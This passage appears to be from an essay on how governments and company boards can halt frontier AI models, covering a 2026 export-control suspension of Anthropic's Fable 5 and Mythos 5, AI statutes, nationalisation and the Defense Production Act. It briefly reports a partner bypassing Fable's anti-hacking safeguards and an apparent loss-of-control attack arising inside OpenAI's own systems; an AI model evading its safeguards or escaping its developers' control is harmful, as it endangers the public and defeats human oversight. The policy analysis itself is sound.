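The US government ordered the fastest stop of 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in early June with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It was the public version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model for selected users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

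Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, even though the letter did not tell it to switch them off for Americans. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of everyone using a model it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

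The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that it required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

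Officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found a way to do so, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that it had received only spoken evidence, and that the technique exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

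On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic agreed to share information about misuse, give the government access to future models before release, and add filters that block harmful hacking requests.

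The episode shows that the American government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. Its legal authority to do so remains unsettled, because Anthropic complied instead of suing and lawyers still question whether export controls can govern access to a model. The order would have been a poor response to the July attack, because American employees could have kept testing and training both models.

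Informal government requests can also influence developers. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer noted that the request had no specific legal basis and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. After the Fable order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

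If the chief executive refused to withdraw a model, a board majority could try to use this power by showing its evidence to the Commerce Department and asking for a similar letter, which no stockholder vote could cancel. The directors would then lose control over the order's scope and duration, and the government might demand early access to the company's next model before lifting it. The directors should exhaust their own powers first, unless they expect the company to ignore them.

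### What AI statutes add

Export controls are an awkward tool because they were not written for AI safety. Most newer laws written for that purpose require disclosure but do not let officials stop anything.

| Authority | Can it take a model off the market? | Can it stop training inside the company? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, in the European Union | No clear power | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
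| California, under SB 53 | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California, under the Unfair Competition Law | If a judge orders it | If a judge orders it | $2,500 per violation, and possibly the profits |
| US Commerce Department, under export controls | In effect, by barring foreign users | Only by excluding foreign staff | Civil and criminal |

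The European Commission has the most explicit power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, under Article 93 of the AI Act, to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before acting, it can demand information, evaluate the model and offer the company a dialogue. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion for refusing. But the power applies only to models on the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe, avoid the fine and continue training its successor in San Francisco.

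SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the statute, a loss of control is such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. That may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws. SB 53 helps a board mainly by making management write down promises that directors can hold it to.

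New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach, though it requires incident reports within 72 hours. The ban would have given a worried director a simple argument that releasing such a model was illegal.

State AI laws also face federal opposition. In spring 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation. Charity and consumer law are harder to block because they apply to every kind of organisation and long predate AI.

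### Nationalisation

A government that wants control over the weights, the staff and the training computers may decide that it has to own the company. Nationalisation can happen quickly if the board agrees. In September 2008 the directors of AIG, an insurer about to run out of cash, accepted an $85 billion government loan in a single evening and gave up a stake of nearly 80%. The board of a healthy developer could not give up so much so easily, because its stockholders would have a far stronger claim that they had lost something valuable.

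The president would need a statute to seize an AI developer without its consent. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no authority to do it. Congress could authorise the seizure, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. A company that had just admitted its model might kill people would be worth much less, and its stockholders and the government would probably fight over the price for years.

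Public ownership would end investors' pressure to continue development and would let the state guard the weights as it guards nuclear material. But the military might want to use the model, and the state could keep accidents secret. Nationalisation makes the public safer only if the government wants to stop development, and a government racing a foreign rival might train models faster than the company did. A board should prefer a temporary takeover supervised by a judge, if Congress authorises one.

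### A government that wants the company to continue

If directors halt a model, the government might oppose them, because officials already have reasons to want the models running. The White House reportedly objected to wider access to Mythos partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power left for the government. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

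Governments have a similar financial interest in keeping AI companies open. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, the Los Angeles Times reports. Bonta sued anyway, but a suit demanding better safeguards costs the state much less than a closure would. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares, according to Not For Private Gain. That stake would be worth $55 billion in a company valued at $1.1 trillion, and the public would lose money if the board closed the company.

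No American statute requires a developer to get permission before shutting down. The law that comes closest to preventing a shutdown is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Officials could argue that this obliges a developer to keep serving the Pentagon. But the law has never been used to keep a service running after the company's directors called it dangerous, and a court might not allow it.

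Officials can also punish a company without issuing an order. In March 2026, after contract talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatens the company's business with the military and military contractors. Anthropic sued. The label did not stop it from training models, and the White House was later reported to be preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's Mythos despite the label. Still, a developer that cut off the Pentagon in a safety crisis could expect similar treatment.

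A board can reduce this danger by withdrawing the model from public bodies in stages, as it would for hospitals. Before announcing a halt, directors should also tell officials privately what they have found, within the limits of securities law. An official who has seen the evidence may prefer a weaker model to a dangerous one. But officials may not be persuaded if the model is dangerous because of the same hacking ability that attracted the military, so directors should secure the weights before talking to them.

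### Whether this is a job for boards at all

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, holds that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk. There are good reasons to agree. A board's tools are for settling disputes among people with a stake in one company, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people with no stake in it. A government could also order every developer under its authority to stop at once, which would stop many of the rivals that might otherwise take up the halted work. Companies obeying such an order would face much less risk under competition law than if they agreed among themselves to stop.

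Governments' record in 2026 was weaker. The one American order that removed a model rested on evidence that officials did not publish, and it addressed misuse by customers. The more serious danger that summer was developing inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff there saw signs of it from May. No government is known to have intervened before the attack, and California sued four months after it. Unless officials have people or monitors inside the laboratories, they will usually learn of such a danger from the company or the victims.

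Tallarita is therefore right that public authorities should have the final say, since no board can bind its rivals or a hostile investor. But those authorities depend on someone inside the company noticing the danger and being willing to report it. Officials may then need weeks to find the legal power to act, and until they do, only the company can stop the run.
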